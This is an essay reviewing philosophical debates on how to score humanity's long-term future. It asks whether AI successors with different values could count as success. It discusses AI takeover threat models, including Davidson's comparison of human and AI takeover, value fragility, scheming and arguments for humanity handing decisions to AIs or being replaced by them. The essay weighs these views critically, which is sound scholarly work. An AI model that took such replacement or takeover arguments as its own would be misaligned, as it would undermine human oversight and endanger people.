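Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to a person's life. Someone with good friends, money and interesting work who also has severe depression is only one problem away from an excellent life, but may be no better off than average. The comparison is persuasive for depression because it spoils the enjoyment of everything else. But other goods can partly replace each other, as when a person with few friends finds satisfaction in her work. If the same is true of civilisations, multiplying exaggerates the harm of one failure.

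The assumption that the factors are independent is even easier to doubt. A society wise enough to treat digital beings well would probably also think carefully about space and about suffering. If all five factors always had the same value, each would still average 0.5, but the mean value of the future would be 1/6, more than five times as high as if they were independent. About 13% of futures would then be mostly-great. Moorhouse makes a similar point in the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025) and sees it as a practical opportunity, since linking the factors could improve the future without raising the average of any of them.

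MacAskill notes that a single decision-maker would link them, since one person's wisdom or folly would affect everything. He counts this as an argument for central control, though he says he feels torn. The model makes central control look safer than it is, because the worst outcome the model includes is a future worth 0.

In *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* (2026), James Brobin calls it a major mistake to limit every factor to between 0 and 1, because a civilisation that spread suffering wildlife through space or mistreated digital beings could be worse than extinction. In a forum discussion in April 2026, *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill left negative futures out to keep the argument focused and didn't consider them very unlikely. But without them, the two-factor model assumes that F is positive. If 90% of surviving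 futures were worth 0.2 and 10% were worth −2, F would be −0.02, and improving the chances of survival would lower the expected value of the future.

Brobin also pointed out that with hundreds of factors, the expected value would be absurdly small. Carl Shulman, another commentator, concluded that if the future's value depends on very many factors at once, fixing some of them would achieve little, because others would still go wrong and leave the result close to nothing. The worlds worth working on would therefore be those that can still be valuable when some factors go wrong. MacAskill answered that this is true with a hundred factors but perhaps not with five.

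Comparing the product model with an average supports Shulman even for five factors, though less dramatically. In the product model, getting one factor exactly right raises the expected value from 1/32 to 1/16, a gain of about 0.03. If value were the average of the five factors, the same success would raise it from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of 0.1. Getting one factor right therefore adds less value in the fragile future, even though that future has more room for improvement.

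The model also treats the future as one society that gets each thing right or wrong everywhere. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) think different groups may divide up space and use it differently. If value adds up across regions, one group's mistakes don't multiply with another's. So if groups that get everything right control a third of the resources, the future is worth at least a third of the best possible one, provided the other groups do nothing actively bad.

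The percentages in the product model describe futures in which nobody tries harder than people do today to find out what is best and bring it about, so they are not forecasts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

### Galaxies and ceilings

The same future's score can differ by a factor of billions depending on the standard used to judge it. Some moral views are linear in resources: twice as many galaxies, used equally well, are worth twice as much. Forethought puts the number of galaxies that humanity could affect at 20 billion. On a linear view, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would score one twenty-billionth as much as the best feasible future. MacAskill and Trammell count anything below a thousandth as nearly worthless, so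 a treaty that kept humanity in its own galaxy for ever would be an existential catastrophe by their definition, even if everyone across its hundreds of billions of star systems were happy.

On a linear view, coming close to the best possible outcome requires putting the galaxies to the right use as well as expanding into them. If the best use of a planet is a thousand times better than a typical good one, a universe of typical good planets scores 0.001. Moorhouse and MacAskill think gaps like this are likely. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and they cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

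In the later paper, MacAskill and Assadi are more cautious and remain agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are far better than the likely ones. Perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may work in a similar way. In their informal polls, most people said they would not accept a 50% risk of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. They also warn against inferring that the likely uses are poor because almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Future people won't choose arrangements at random, just as General Motors doesn't assemble parts at random.

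On other views, value is bounded, so it approaches a ceiling however many good things a future contains. These views seem to imply that a common-sense utopia would achieve most of the possible value, because a single solar system might be enough to get near the ceiling. Whether they do imply this depends on two further choices.

A ceiling on value could apply to the whole universe or only to the difference that humanity makes. If the universe is vast and contains many alien civilisations, everything humanity could do would change its total value only slightly. A small enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight, so within humanity's reach, value would rise almost in proportion to resources. A view with a universal ceiling is therefore about as demanding as a linear one.

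The other choice is whether to apply the ceiling to goods and bads separately or to the balance between them. Suppose *x* star systems full of good lives are worth 1 − 2<sup>−*x*</sup>, so a single system gets halfway to the ceiling of 1, and star systems full of misery count equally in the other direction. With about 10<sup>22</sup> stars within reach, three futures score as follows.

| View | One star system used well | The Milky Way used well | Every star used well except one, which is full of misery |
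|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10<sup>−22</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | Almost 1 |
| Ceiling on the whole universe | About the same as linear | About the same as linear | Almost 1 |
| Ceiling on humanity's difference, goods and bads separate | 0.5 | Almost 1 | 0.5 |
| Ceiling on humanity's difference, goods and bads combined | 0.5 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |

In the third row, the goods have already reached their limit, so adding more cannot make up for the one miserable star system. A second miserable system would lower the score to 0.25. If bads have no limit, or count for more than goods, even less misery would be enough to ruin the future's value. Views like this do not require a very large future, but they do require one with practically nothing bad in it, which may be as hard to achieve as filling the universe.

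The view in the last row is the only one that lets a future score highly without being vast or nearly perfect, but it has its own problems. For example, a million galaxies of misery and exactly enough good galaxies to cancel them out together score 0. Adding one happy star system raises the score to 0.5, which means one star system could turn a universe with a million galaxies of misery into a mostly-great future. A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary suggested avoiding this by multiplying average wellbeing by a measure of population that levels off. MacAskill recognised this as a version of a view proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, and agreed that it solves this particular problem.

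He thinks it still shares a more serious problem. Suffering does not seem to have a limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, a hell that filled the reachable universe would be about 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who gave that hell a chance above one in 10<sup>22</sup> would have to conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation. A commentator on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, replied that vast numbers of miserable lives are unlikely as long as people can choose to die. But farmed animals can't make that choice, and digital beings might not be able to either.

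Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are demanding and only a small share are not. The problems they find with undemanding views are real, but linear views have a comparable one. They imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will find that at least as hard to accept as the idea that one star system could tip the value of a whole universe. Counting how many kinds of view are demanding also doesn't show how probable those views are. And on the value-relative account, someone whose considered values have a low upper limit is not mistaken to call a happy civilization spanning the Milky Way a success.

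### When the standards are uncertain or have no scale

Someone unsure which view is right might average the scores, but the average depends on an arbitrary choice. In Forethought's example, a person splits their confidence equally among an unbounded view, a view with a ceiling and a floor, and a view with only a ceiling. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the first view and 0.8 on the other two. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on the first two and −10,000 on the third.

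A safe plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

| Way of scoring | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded view | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling only | 0.77 | −999 |
| Average, if all three views agree on the gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
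| Average, if the unbounded and ceiling-only views agree on how bad the worst future is | 167 | 1,667 |

The last two rows use the same moral beliefs and the same probabilities. In the final row, the unbounded view's scores are 10,000 times as large, so that its worst future is as bad as the worst future on the ceiling-only view. This change reverses the recommendation. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give the unbounded view more influence. Otherwise, they argue, if astronomers discovered that the universe was a billion times larger, people would have a reason to almost ignore that view. This is a good argument against fixing the gap between extinction and the best future, but it does not establish which method to use instead. MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that philosophers have not agreed on a method, or even on whether such comparisons make sense.

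Some values don't fit on the scale. To use it, a person must be able to rank every pair of gambles consistently. Someone can't do this if they think a future of great art is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to a future of great kindness. Parfit couldn't readily use the scale for muzak and Mozart either, since he denied that their values lie on one scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their method leaves out such views. People who hold them can still say in many cases that one future is better than another, but they can't accept or deny the claim that the future will reach 10% of its potential.

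Even people who can use the score can easily misread a low one. Moorhouse warned in the forum discussion that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best may sound barren, though it could be far better than the present and its joys would be just as real. The score measures how far a future falls short of the best possible one, but most people who ask whether a future went well want to know how its inhabitants live.

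### Whether anyone can raise the score

Whether a problem is worth working on depends on how neglected and how difficult it is, as well as on its size. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. They say that if their case for working on flourishing is wrong, the estimate of difficulty is probably the reason. If progress on flourishing were 10,000 times harder, it would no longer have an advantage over survival. A country or a foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic by itself, but rules for dividing up space or for the rights of digital beings need wide agreement, sometimes from people who would lose by them.

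Their main reason for hope is that work on AI safety also looked hopeless a decade ago and now supports dozens of organisations. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether anyone is safer as a result. That is a fair question, because a field's growth shows that people can find work to do but doesn't show that the work reduces the risk.

The claim about neglect is also open to doubt. MacAskill argues that people badly want to stay alive, so they will spend much more on survival as the dangers become obvious, while few will ever care about subtle moral errors thousands of years from now. Rohin Shah replies that people regularly fail to protect themselves when doing so takes foresight. They spend more on local sports teams than on research into ageing, which kills most people.

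Another worry is that nobody knows which actions would help. Brobin notes that a space treaty signed now could block a better one that advanced AI might help write later. Ben West, commenting on the launch of the series, said that preventing extinction often seems one of the most reliable ways to promote flourishing. His example of an action with less certain effects was giving digital beings legal rights, which might protect them from harm but could also leave humans outnumbered and powerless.

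Always putting survival first can lower the expected value of the future. Bostrom suggested a rule of thumb of this kind, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but permanently reduce the value of the future by 5%. Following maxipok would mean choosing the government, even though this lowers expected value from 99 to 95, on a scale where 100 is the value of a future with neither the risk nor the government.

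A commentator on *Against Maxipok* objected that a rule of thumb only needs to work well most of the time, and that most lock-ins would probably destroy over 90% of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes anyway. Another pointed out that rival powers can agree not to end the world much more easily than they can agree on what to do with it. Both are good reasons to focus treaties on survival, but neither shows that smaller permanent losses don't matter.

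### Improving the world as it is

Some critics doubt that a distant ideal should guide anyone's choices. *Better Futures* compares humanity to an expedition looking for a small island. In the April 2026 discussion, a reader named Rafael preferred to compare society to a ship already sailing through better and worse waters. Since the series says the expedition will probably miss the island, he asked why people shouldn't improve the ship and head for good waters nearby. He cited the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal.

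Suppose the future is on course for a score of 0.05. A modest reform would certainly raise it to 0.06. A bold plan would reach 0.9 if it worked and leave the score at 0.04 if it failed. With a 1% chance of success, the bold plan has an expected value of about 0.049, which is worse than doing nothing. With a 5% chance, its expected value is 0.083, which is better than the reform. The choice depends on a probability that nobody can estimate to within a few percentage points.

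Moorhouse agreed with much of this, including that the strategy most likely to produce a great future might do harm in every other case, for instance by giving one group enormous power in the hope that the group would use it well. He also said that the action with the highest expected value need not be the right one. He hopes that aiming high and improving things gradually will mostly involve the same steps, since both are reasons to avoid concentrating power.

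Like the critics, MacAskill distrusts blueprints for an ideal society because of the harm utopian movements did in the 20th century. He also assumes that people today have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He therefore aims for viatopia, a state from which society could find its own way, rather than a particular destination.

A commenter called lilly asked why none of this resembled ordinary work on global health and animal welfare, such as developing vaccines, which also aims to improve the future. Another reader answered that the effects of such work may fade over thousands of years, while decisions about AI or space could become permanent. That is a reason to look for permanent decisions, but we still wouldn't know whether they would turn out well. A vaccine has little if any effect on the score of the whole future, but a large and fairly certain effect on the people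 who would otherwise have fallen ill.

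## Whether a future run by AI with different values could be a success

Scoring a future on Forethought's scale requires deciding which successors to humanity are valuable. If machines replaced humanity and settled the galaxy in pursuit of goals no human had chosen, some writers would celebrate this as the next stage of life, and some would first ask whether the machines were conscious and happy. Others would say that nearly all of the future's value had been lost, and a few would side with humanity even if the machines were better than us.

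### Welcoming whatever is more capable

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. He expected them to outgrow their makers, and thought people should help them and eventually bow out, as parents do.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (which trains systems by rewarding them for success), takes a similar view in *The future of AI* (2026). He describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, which people should meet with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI will succeed humanity because no single body decides for humanity how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources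 and power over time.

Even if every step is right, the conclusion is only a prediction. Welcoming it requires a standard by which greater intelligence is a success. If that standard is intelligence or power itself, it belongs to the measured-outcome account, and an unconscious machine that outwitted everyone to make paperclips would count as a success. Sutton also told Patel that people can choose whether to see such beings as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. That fits the value-relative account better, but on that account people who are horrified are not making a mistake.

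### Replacing people with beings that live better

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) holds successors to a higher standard. He assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, love and artistic insight, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human vices such as cruelty and bias.

Shiller's main premise is that we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. Most people accept that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate, even though the victims might not have existed otherwise. Shiller argues that if we have a reason not to make the future worse for whoever lives in it, we have a similar reason to make it better.

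The rest of the argument is about resources. Suppose the Earth can support either 10 billion humans at a wellbeing level of 60 or 20 billion artificial beings at level 90. The artificial population has both the higher average and the higher total, at 1,800 billion units compared with 600 billion. Shiller concludes that the decent thing would be to let humanity die out and give the resources to the artificial beings. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the final generation would have its artificial progeny for company.

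He considers the objection that imperfection makes life meaningful, and replies that designers could include whichever imperfections do so. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of illness and frustration. He also argues that starting from scratch is probably easier than perfecting human beings, whose bodies nobody designed for repair. If humans add valuable diversity, he thinks small communities of them would be enough to preserve it.

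This argument appeals to how good the future is overall, not how good it is for particular people, and it depends on which theory of population ethics is right. On the person-affecting view that counts only people who exist in both futures, neither the later humans nor the artificial beings count, so replacement brings no gain that could outweigh the harm to the last humans. Shiller says sceptics may read the paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

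The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella asks instead whether AI would be a "worthy successor", which he defines as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new powers, so a contented machine civilisation that had stopped exploring might meet Shiller's standard but not his.

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that artificial offspring could also make present lives more meaningful. He draws on Scheffler's idea that much of what people do depends on others living after them. Artificial offspring could be those others by carrying on human projects, but only if they cared about those projects.

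### How a small error could lose nearly everything

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) casts doubt mainly on Shiller's assumption that designers could easily leave out the vices and keep the virtues. Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail. He doesn't object to strange beings with pleasures he could never understand. He expects them if things go right, and a dull future if the goals don't inherit those morals.

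He imagines minds that have all but one human value. A mind without boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feeling of helping a friend or making a discovery, without caring whether it had done either. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky claims that more than one such omission would be enough to make the future worthless. A product model like Forethought's shows how an AI could cause this. Suppose a society divides 10 units of resources between pleasure, *p*, and variety, *n*, and the true value is *p* × *n*. It starts with 2 units on pleasure and 8 on variety, for a value of 16. An AI that cares only about pleasure then starts moving resources from variety to pleasure. At 5 and 5, the value has risen to 25, and everyone is delighted. But the AI keeps going,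 and the value falls back to 16 at 8 and 2, then to zero at 10 and 0.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Pleasure was a good guide to value within the range the society had experienced, but a terrible one at the extreme. How strongly the AI optimises matters as much as the error in the measure, since an AI that stopped at 5 would have done well.

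The kind of error matters too. Suppose another AI cares about both goods but gives pleasure one and a half times as much weight as variety. It would choose 6 and 4, for a value of 24, or 96% of the maximum. In this model, weighing a good slightly wrongly does far less damage than leaving it out. Yudkowsky's best-known examples are all omissions, and the writer Katja Grace has pointed out that these are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different.

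*On the fragility of values* considers an AI that has all the right values plus an unwanted one, and concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has fully specified them. Whether that is true depends on how the AI's goals trade off. If an AI wants happy people and paperclips, and the value of each rises with the square root of the resources spent on it, the AI will spend half its resources on each. People then get about 71% of the happiness they could have had. If the value of each instead rises in proportion to the resources spent, and paperclips take even 1% fewer resources per unit of value, the AI will make only paperclips. A commenter adds that things can be plentiful without anyone aiming at them, as carbon dioxide is today. This is somewhat reassuring about goods that come as by-products, but not about goods that use up resources the AI wants for something else.

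Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not come to dislike repetition, even though exploring is useful. An efficient mind would explore only until further search stopped being useful, and then repeat the best thing it had found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because they happened to evolve that way. A paperclip maximiser also wouldn't decide that its goal was wrong and rewrite it, because it chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips, and rewriting the goal would lead to fewer.

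He gives the same reply to people who think insisting on human values is provincial. The hope for a galaxy of diverse and fascinating minds is a preference that some humans have, and such a galaxy won't come about unless someone who wants it has influence. "Worth" here means worth by a standard found in human brains, so the argument belongs to the value-relative account. A realist can also use it by adding that human values are roughly correct.

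### Whether the argument condemns other people too

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why the fragility argument should apply only to machines. People's values also differ, and the argument does not establish how small a difference is safe. If a slightly wrong goal leads to a worthless future, then a future optimised by another person might be worthless too.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe of repeated bliss, or with people living in experience machines. Yudkowsky treats both futures as worthless, so by his standard these friends would be little better than paperclip maximisers if they still held these views after reflection. Classical and negative utilitarians read the same blogs and think in similar ways. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing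 suffering, would empty it. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about exactly which state of mind is the best kind of pleasure.

Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. The lines share a track through the familiar stations, just as moral theories agree that charity is good and theft is wrong. Further out, the lines separate and end in opposite corners of the map, as the theories' conclusions do in unfamiliar situations.

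Taken to its limit, the argument would lead people to distrust even their future selves. A person's values may shift a little after a documentary or a love affair, so each person could safely trust only their present self to rule the universe. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks several of the assumptions behind the usual case for worrying about AI push towards it, and that anyone who wants to stop before reaching it has to say where and why.

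People who worry about AIs' values but not about other humans' values usually hope that humans would converge if they reflected. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky himself argues that reality corrects false beliefs but not goals, so a mind that resolves its inconsistencies could end up with almost any goals. Human minds are full of inconsistencies too, so the same argument could apply to them. People share genes, bodies and upbringings, which should make them more alike than a human and an AI, but not necessarily alike enough to converge.

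The pleasure-and-variety model suggests a partial answer. Two people who care about all the same things in slightly different proportions would each do nearly as well under the other's rule as under their own. People whose ideals leave out something that others consider essential are much more dangerous to each other. Carlsmith's friends are an example of the second case, but many ordinary disagreements, such as how much to spend on art versus medicine, are closer to the first. An AI that had learned the whole range of human concerns but weighed them oddly would also do fairly well.

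Many human desires are also easy to satisfy, which might help. Someone who wants a good life for herself and her family needs very little of a galaxy's resources, so the rest might be used according to impartial ideals. Carlsmith points out that this too is an assumption, and that if limited desires make humans safe, engineers might give AIs the same kind of desires.

His own reply is that people have never relied on sharing exactly the same values. They rely partly on checks and balances, so they seldom find out what their neighbours would do with unlimited power. On this view, the problem is giving any one agent control of the whole future. But dividing power among many AIs isn't enough if none of them wants anything good, so good agents need enough power to protect themselves.

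A commenter uses population growth to argue that adding powerful agents with different values isn't always bad for us. Each of us has a smaller share of power on an Earth with 8 billion people than we would with 800 million, but most of us don't regret the larger population, presumably because other people trade, invent things and keep us company. The commenter concedes that AIs might be warlike or form a coalition against humans. Those are the important differences, because the rest of humanity has never had a common interest in getting rid of any one person.

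### Value without shared goals

People and AIs could pursue different ends and still lead lives that are good in themselves. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) quotes an earlier post by Paul Christiano on how happy we should be if an AI that does not share our preferences flourished on its own terms. Christiano thought optimists picture AIs as children who will make strange new art among the stars. He considered it just as accurate to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit.

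Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI, one that tries to do what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and the aligned AI 100, a good successor must be worth at least 90. He thinks some unaligned AIs would pass this demanding test. His main example is a civilisation that evolves inside a simulation of the Earth, with a history much like ours. He would hesitate to condemn it for being foreign, just as he would hesitate to wrong the inhabitants of another star system. He guessed that AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover 25% of the value lost by failing to align them, though he could imagine the figure being zero or above 90%.

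Christiano also distinguishes between an AI deserving kindness because it can suffer and an AI wanting good things for the rest of the universe. These are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. Companies could build an AI that was very good at seeming sympathetic but cared only about profit, and anyone who opposed giving it power might seem monstrous. Even if people knew how to build a good successor, Christiano would prefer an aligned AI, because it would leave them free to change their minds.

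Barnett is more optimistic about unaligned AIs. He judges them by total utilitarianism, under which human preferences have no special status. He doubts that unaligned AIs would be less likely than aligned ones to be conscious or to create conscious beings.

Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Many theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a sophisticated AI might process information in the required way whatever its goals. An AI that wanted paperclips might enjoy making them, much as a person enjoys buying a luxury watch. Because companies train AIs largely on human writing, Barnett expects even unaligned AIs to have goals that humans would recognise.

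Few humans try to create new happy beings on a large scale. Many would rather preserve wilderness than cover it with data centres full of contented digital minds. Barnett expects people who controlled aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. AIs with different values could easily do better by utilitarian standards. He tentatively concludes that aligning AI may be roughly neutral by those standards, but finds it more clearly valuable for people who want the human species to survive or who care most about those now living.

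In the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a critic replied that most of the value will come from whoever deliberately tries to create it. Suppose 1% of resources go to designing the best possible lives, and each unit spent this way produces 1,000 times as much value as a unit spent on ordinary economic activity. Of every 100 units, the one spent on designing lives then yields 1,000 units of value, and the other 99 yield 99 in total. If so, it matters much more whether a few humans are more likely than a few AIs to want the right thing, and it hardly matters that most humans are selfish.

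Another commenter, Rohin, suggested thinking about that by imagining a million possible sets of values that use human moral concepts. Humans hold some of them, including Rohin's own, and AIs hold a random selection. With invented numbers, if humans hold 1,000 sets and divide resources equally among them, Rohin's values get a thousandth of the total. If the AIs also hold 1,000 and divide resources the same way, Rohin's values have only a one in 1,000 chance of being included, so their expected share is a millionth.

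The comparison strongly favours humans only if the other 999,999 sets of values are nearly worthless by Rohin's standard. That is the fragility claim again, and if it is true, most humans would be almost as disappointing as most AIs. Barnett's conclusion also depends heavily on his optimism about AI consciousness, since under hedonistic utilitarianism, an AI civilisation without consciousness would have no value.

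### Takeover by a person or by a machine

Comparing AI with humanity as a whole may make human control look better than it would be, since a small group of people could use AI to seize power. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, leans towards the view that such a takeover would be worse than one by AI.

Davidson first compares how humans and AIs get their characters. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. AI developers try to reward only honest and helpful behaviour, and they can monitor a model far more closely than a society can monitor its members. He finds current models kinder and more patient than most people.

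But a takeover is evidence about whoever carried it out. As an invented example, suppose humans are equally likely to score 40, 50 or 60 for moral character, while AIs have a one-in-three chance of scoring 0 and a two-in-three chance of scoring 90. The average AI scores 60 and the average human scores 50. But if only those who score below 45 would seize power, a human who seizes power scores 40 and an AI that does so scores 0. People know less about what future AIs will want than about what humans want, so learning that an AI has seized power should change their opinion of it more than it would for a human.

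Davidson thinks this overstates the point, because seizing power may be less a sign of an agent's ultimate aims than of its unwillingness to cooperate or accept correction. Developers could fail to make an AI obedient but still make it care about human happiness. Humans who take over, however, are disproportionately likely to be ruthless and self-obsessed, and some enjoy cruelty or want revenge. An AI with alien goals might waste the universe, but it would lack the motives that could lead a sadist to make the universe worse than empty.

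His strongest caveat is that future models may spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward success and efficiency, and only a little on being kind. An AI with the resulting drives might use the future for something with almost no value to humans. In a discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that several people on the forum had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

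The two sides may be worried about different dangers. Someone who mainly fears a wasted future has reason to prefer a human ruler, who would probably want some friendship, love and games in it, while someone who mainly fears deliberate torment has more reason to prefer the AI.

### What language models value

Researchers have started to measure what current models value. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of outcomes described in words. They used thousands of these choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. Larger models were more consistent. For example, they less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the results were ugly. The estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

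Probably no developer wanted that exchange rate, so the study is evidence that models can acquire preferences by accident. But the questions required a choice between two options, with no ties allowed, and a slight tilt in the answers can become a large exchange rate when researchers fit a curve to them. The preferences a model expresses on a questionnaire also may not guide what it does in a task such as planning a hospital.

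*Values in the Wild* (2025), by Huang, Durmus, McCain and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, looked at ordinary use instead. They sampled 700,000 anonymised conversations with the company's Claude models and kept about 308,000 in which the answer involved some judgment. They counted 3,307 distinct values in these conversations. The most common were everyday ones such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%, usually when someone asked for something harmful.

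This evidence is closer to actual conduct than questionnaire answers are, and it is mostly reassuring. But a Claude model did the labelling and may share the blind spots of the models it judged. Much of what the study recorded also reflects users' requests, since almost any assistant will be professional when asked to edit a business letter. Both studies cover models now several generations old.

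Neither method can settle the question of fragility. In the pleasure-and-variety example, an AI that cared only about pleasure and one that cared about both would at first both advise moving some resources from variety to pleasure. They would disagree only after passing 5. Studies of everyday requests cover the part of the range where good and bad values are hardest to tell apart.

### Handing over on purpose

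In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. The blogger thinks AIs could be wiser, kinder and quicker than any human government. The best candidates would be AIs that think hard about ethics and change their values when they find good arguments, because humans will probably never settle the hard moral questions by themselves, or act on the answers if they do.

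The blogger guesses that a compromise among reasonable moral views would achieve less than 10% of what the correct values could, and that a future nobody steers would achieve less than 10% of what the compromise would. If so, the unsteered future would achieve less than 1% of the best, which is why the blogger thinks handing over to AIs looks worth the risk. But the AIs must first show that they are not scheming, do philosophy better than the best humans, remain open to changing their minds, and prove themselves on smaller decisions such as running a company.

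The plan doesn't require settling whether moral realism is true. If there are objective moral facts, the AIs would act on them, which fits the impersonal-good account of success. If there aren't, they would act on behalf of a parliament of the views humans would hold after ideal reflection, which makes success relative to human values.

The blogger's proposal depends on recognising good moral philosophy. The blogger suggests surveying professional philosophers, designing tests, and then asking the AIs themselves whether moral facts exist. Philosophers can judge whether an argument is careful, but careful philosophers disagree about population ethics, so they have no agreed answer to check the AI's against. An AI might also reason flawlessly from slightly odd intuitions. This is a good reason to keep the handover reversible for as long as possible, though that gets harder as AIs gain control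 of courts and armies.

People who dislike being governed by machines might accept a division of territory. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans could keep the solar system and a good share of other resources, while AIs decide what to do with the rest of space. Most people's wishes concern the Earth and its surroundings, so both sides could get most of what they want. The arrangement would please a utilitarian much more than someone who thinks distant galaxies should also belong to humanity.

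### Loyalty to humanity

Some people would reject even a very good successor because it wasn't human. Bernard Williams defended this attitude in *The Human Prejudice*. He argued that humans matter more *to us*, and he saw no reason to apologise for that. He denied that they matter more from the point of view of the universe, because he thought the universe has no point of view.

Critics compare this preference to racism and say that moral status should depend on features such as rationality or the capacity to suffer. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) explains that Williams asked why those features should count. If they count because we care about them, then being human should count too, since we also care about that. If the critics think those features are better in themselves, Williams suspected them of imagining that our talents are "being cheered on by the universe".

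Williams imagined alien visitors who are wiser and better than us and conclude that removing us would improve the universe. People who judge only by rationality and wellbeing might have to help the aliens. Williams thought humans could resist out of loyalty to their own kind, as a people might resist a stronger culture that wanted to absorb it. His view is a clear example of the value-relative account, because the aliens' plan could succeed by their own standard and humans would still have a reason to fight it.

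Julian Savulescu objected that racists could also favour their own group without offering any further reason. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work. Racists usually invent facts about other races to justify themselves, whereas most people who favour humans feel no need to. That is a fair account of what Williams meant, but a racist who invented nothing would be just as objectionable, so this difference can't be what makes loyalty to humanity acceptable. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes, raises the same problem by asking which group loyalties are admirable and why loyalty to humanity should need no defence.

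One defence of loyalty to humanity is that it need not involve contempt for others. Williams thought that concern for other animals grows out of human sympathies, and a person can be loyal to her family without thinking other families worthless. But a mother who saves her own child from a fire first is not entitled to burn down the neighbours' house to heat her own. Similarly, loyalty could justify defending humanity against an AI that wanted to destroy it, but not mistreating conscious AIs or claiming every star.

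It is less clear what loyalty implies about Shiller's proposal. Williams's aliens want to get rid of living people, and anyone may resist that in self-defence. Under Shiller's plan, nobody dies early or has to give up having children. Someone who objects out of loyalty has to care about the species itself, as the last speakers of a language may want it to outlive them even if their grandchildren are happy speaking another.

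## Whether human values agree enough to set one standard

People who know all the same facts about a dying language can still disagree about whether its death is a loss, and some disagree about humanity's end in the same way. On the impersonal-good account, one side is mistaken. An antirealist can say this too by replacing "the correct moral view" with the preferences people would have after ideal reflection, as MacAskill suggests in Forethought's series on better futures.

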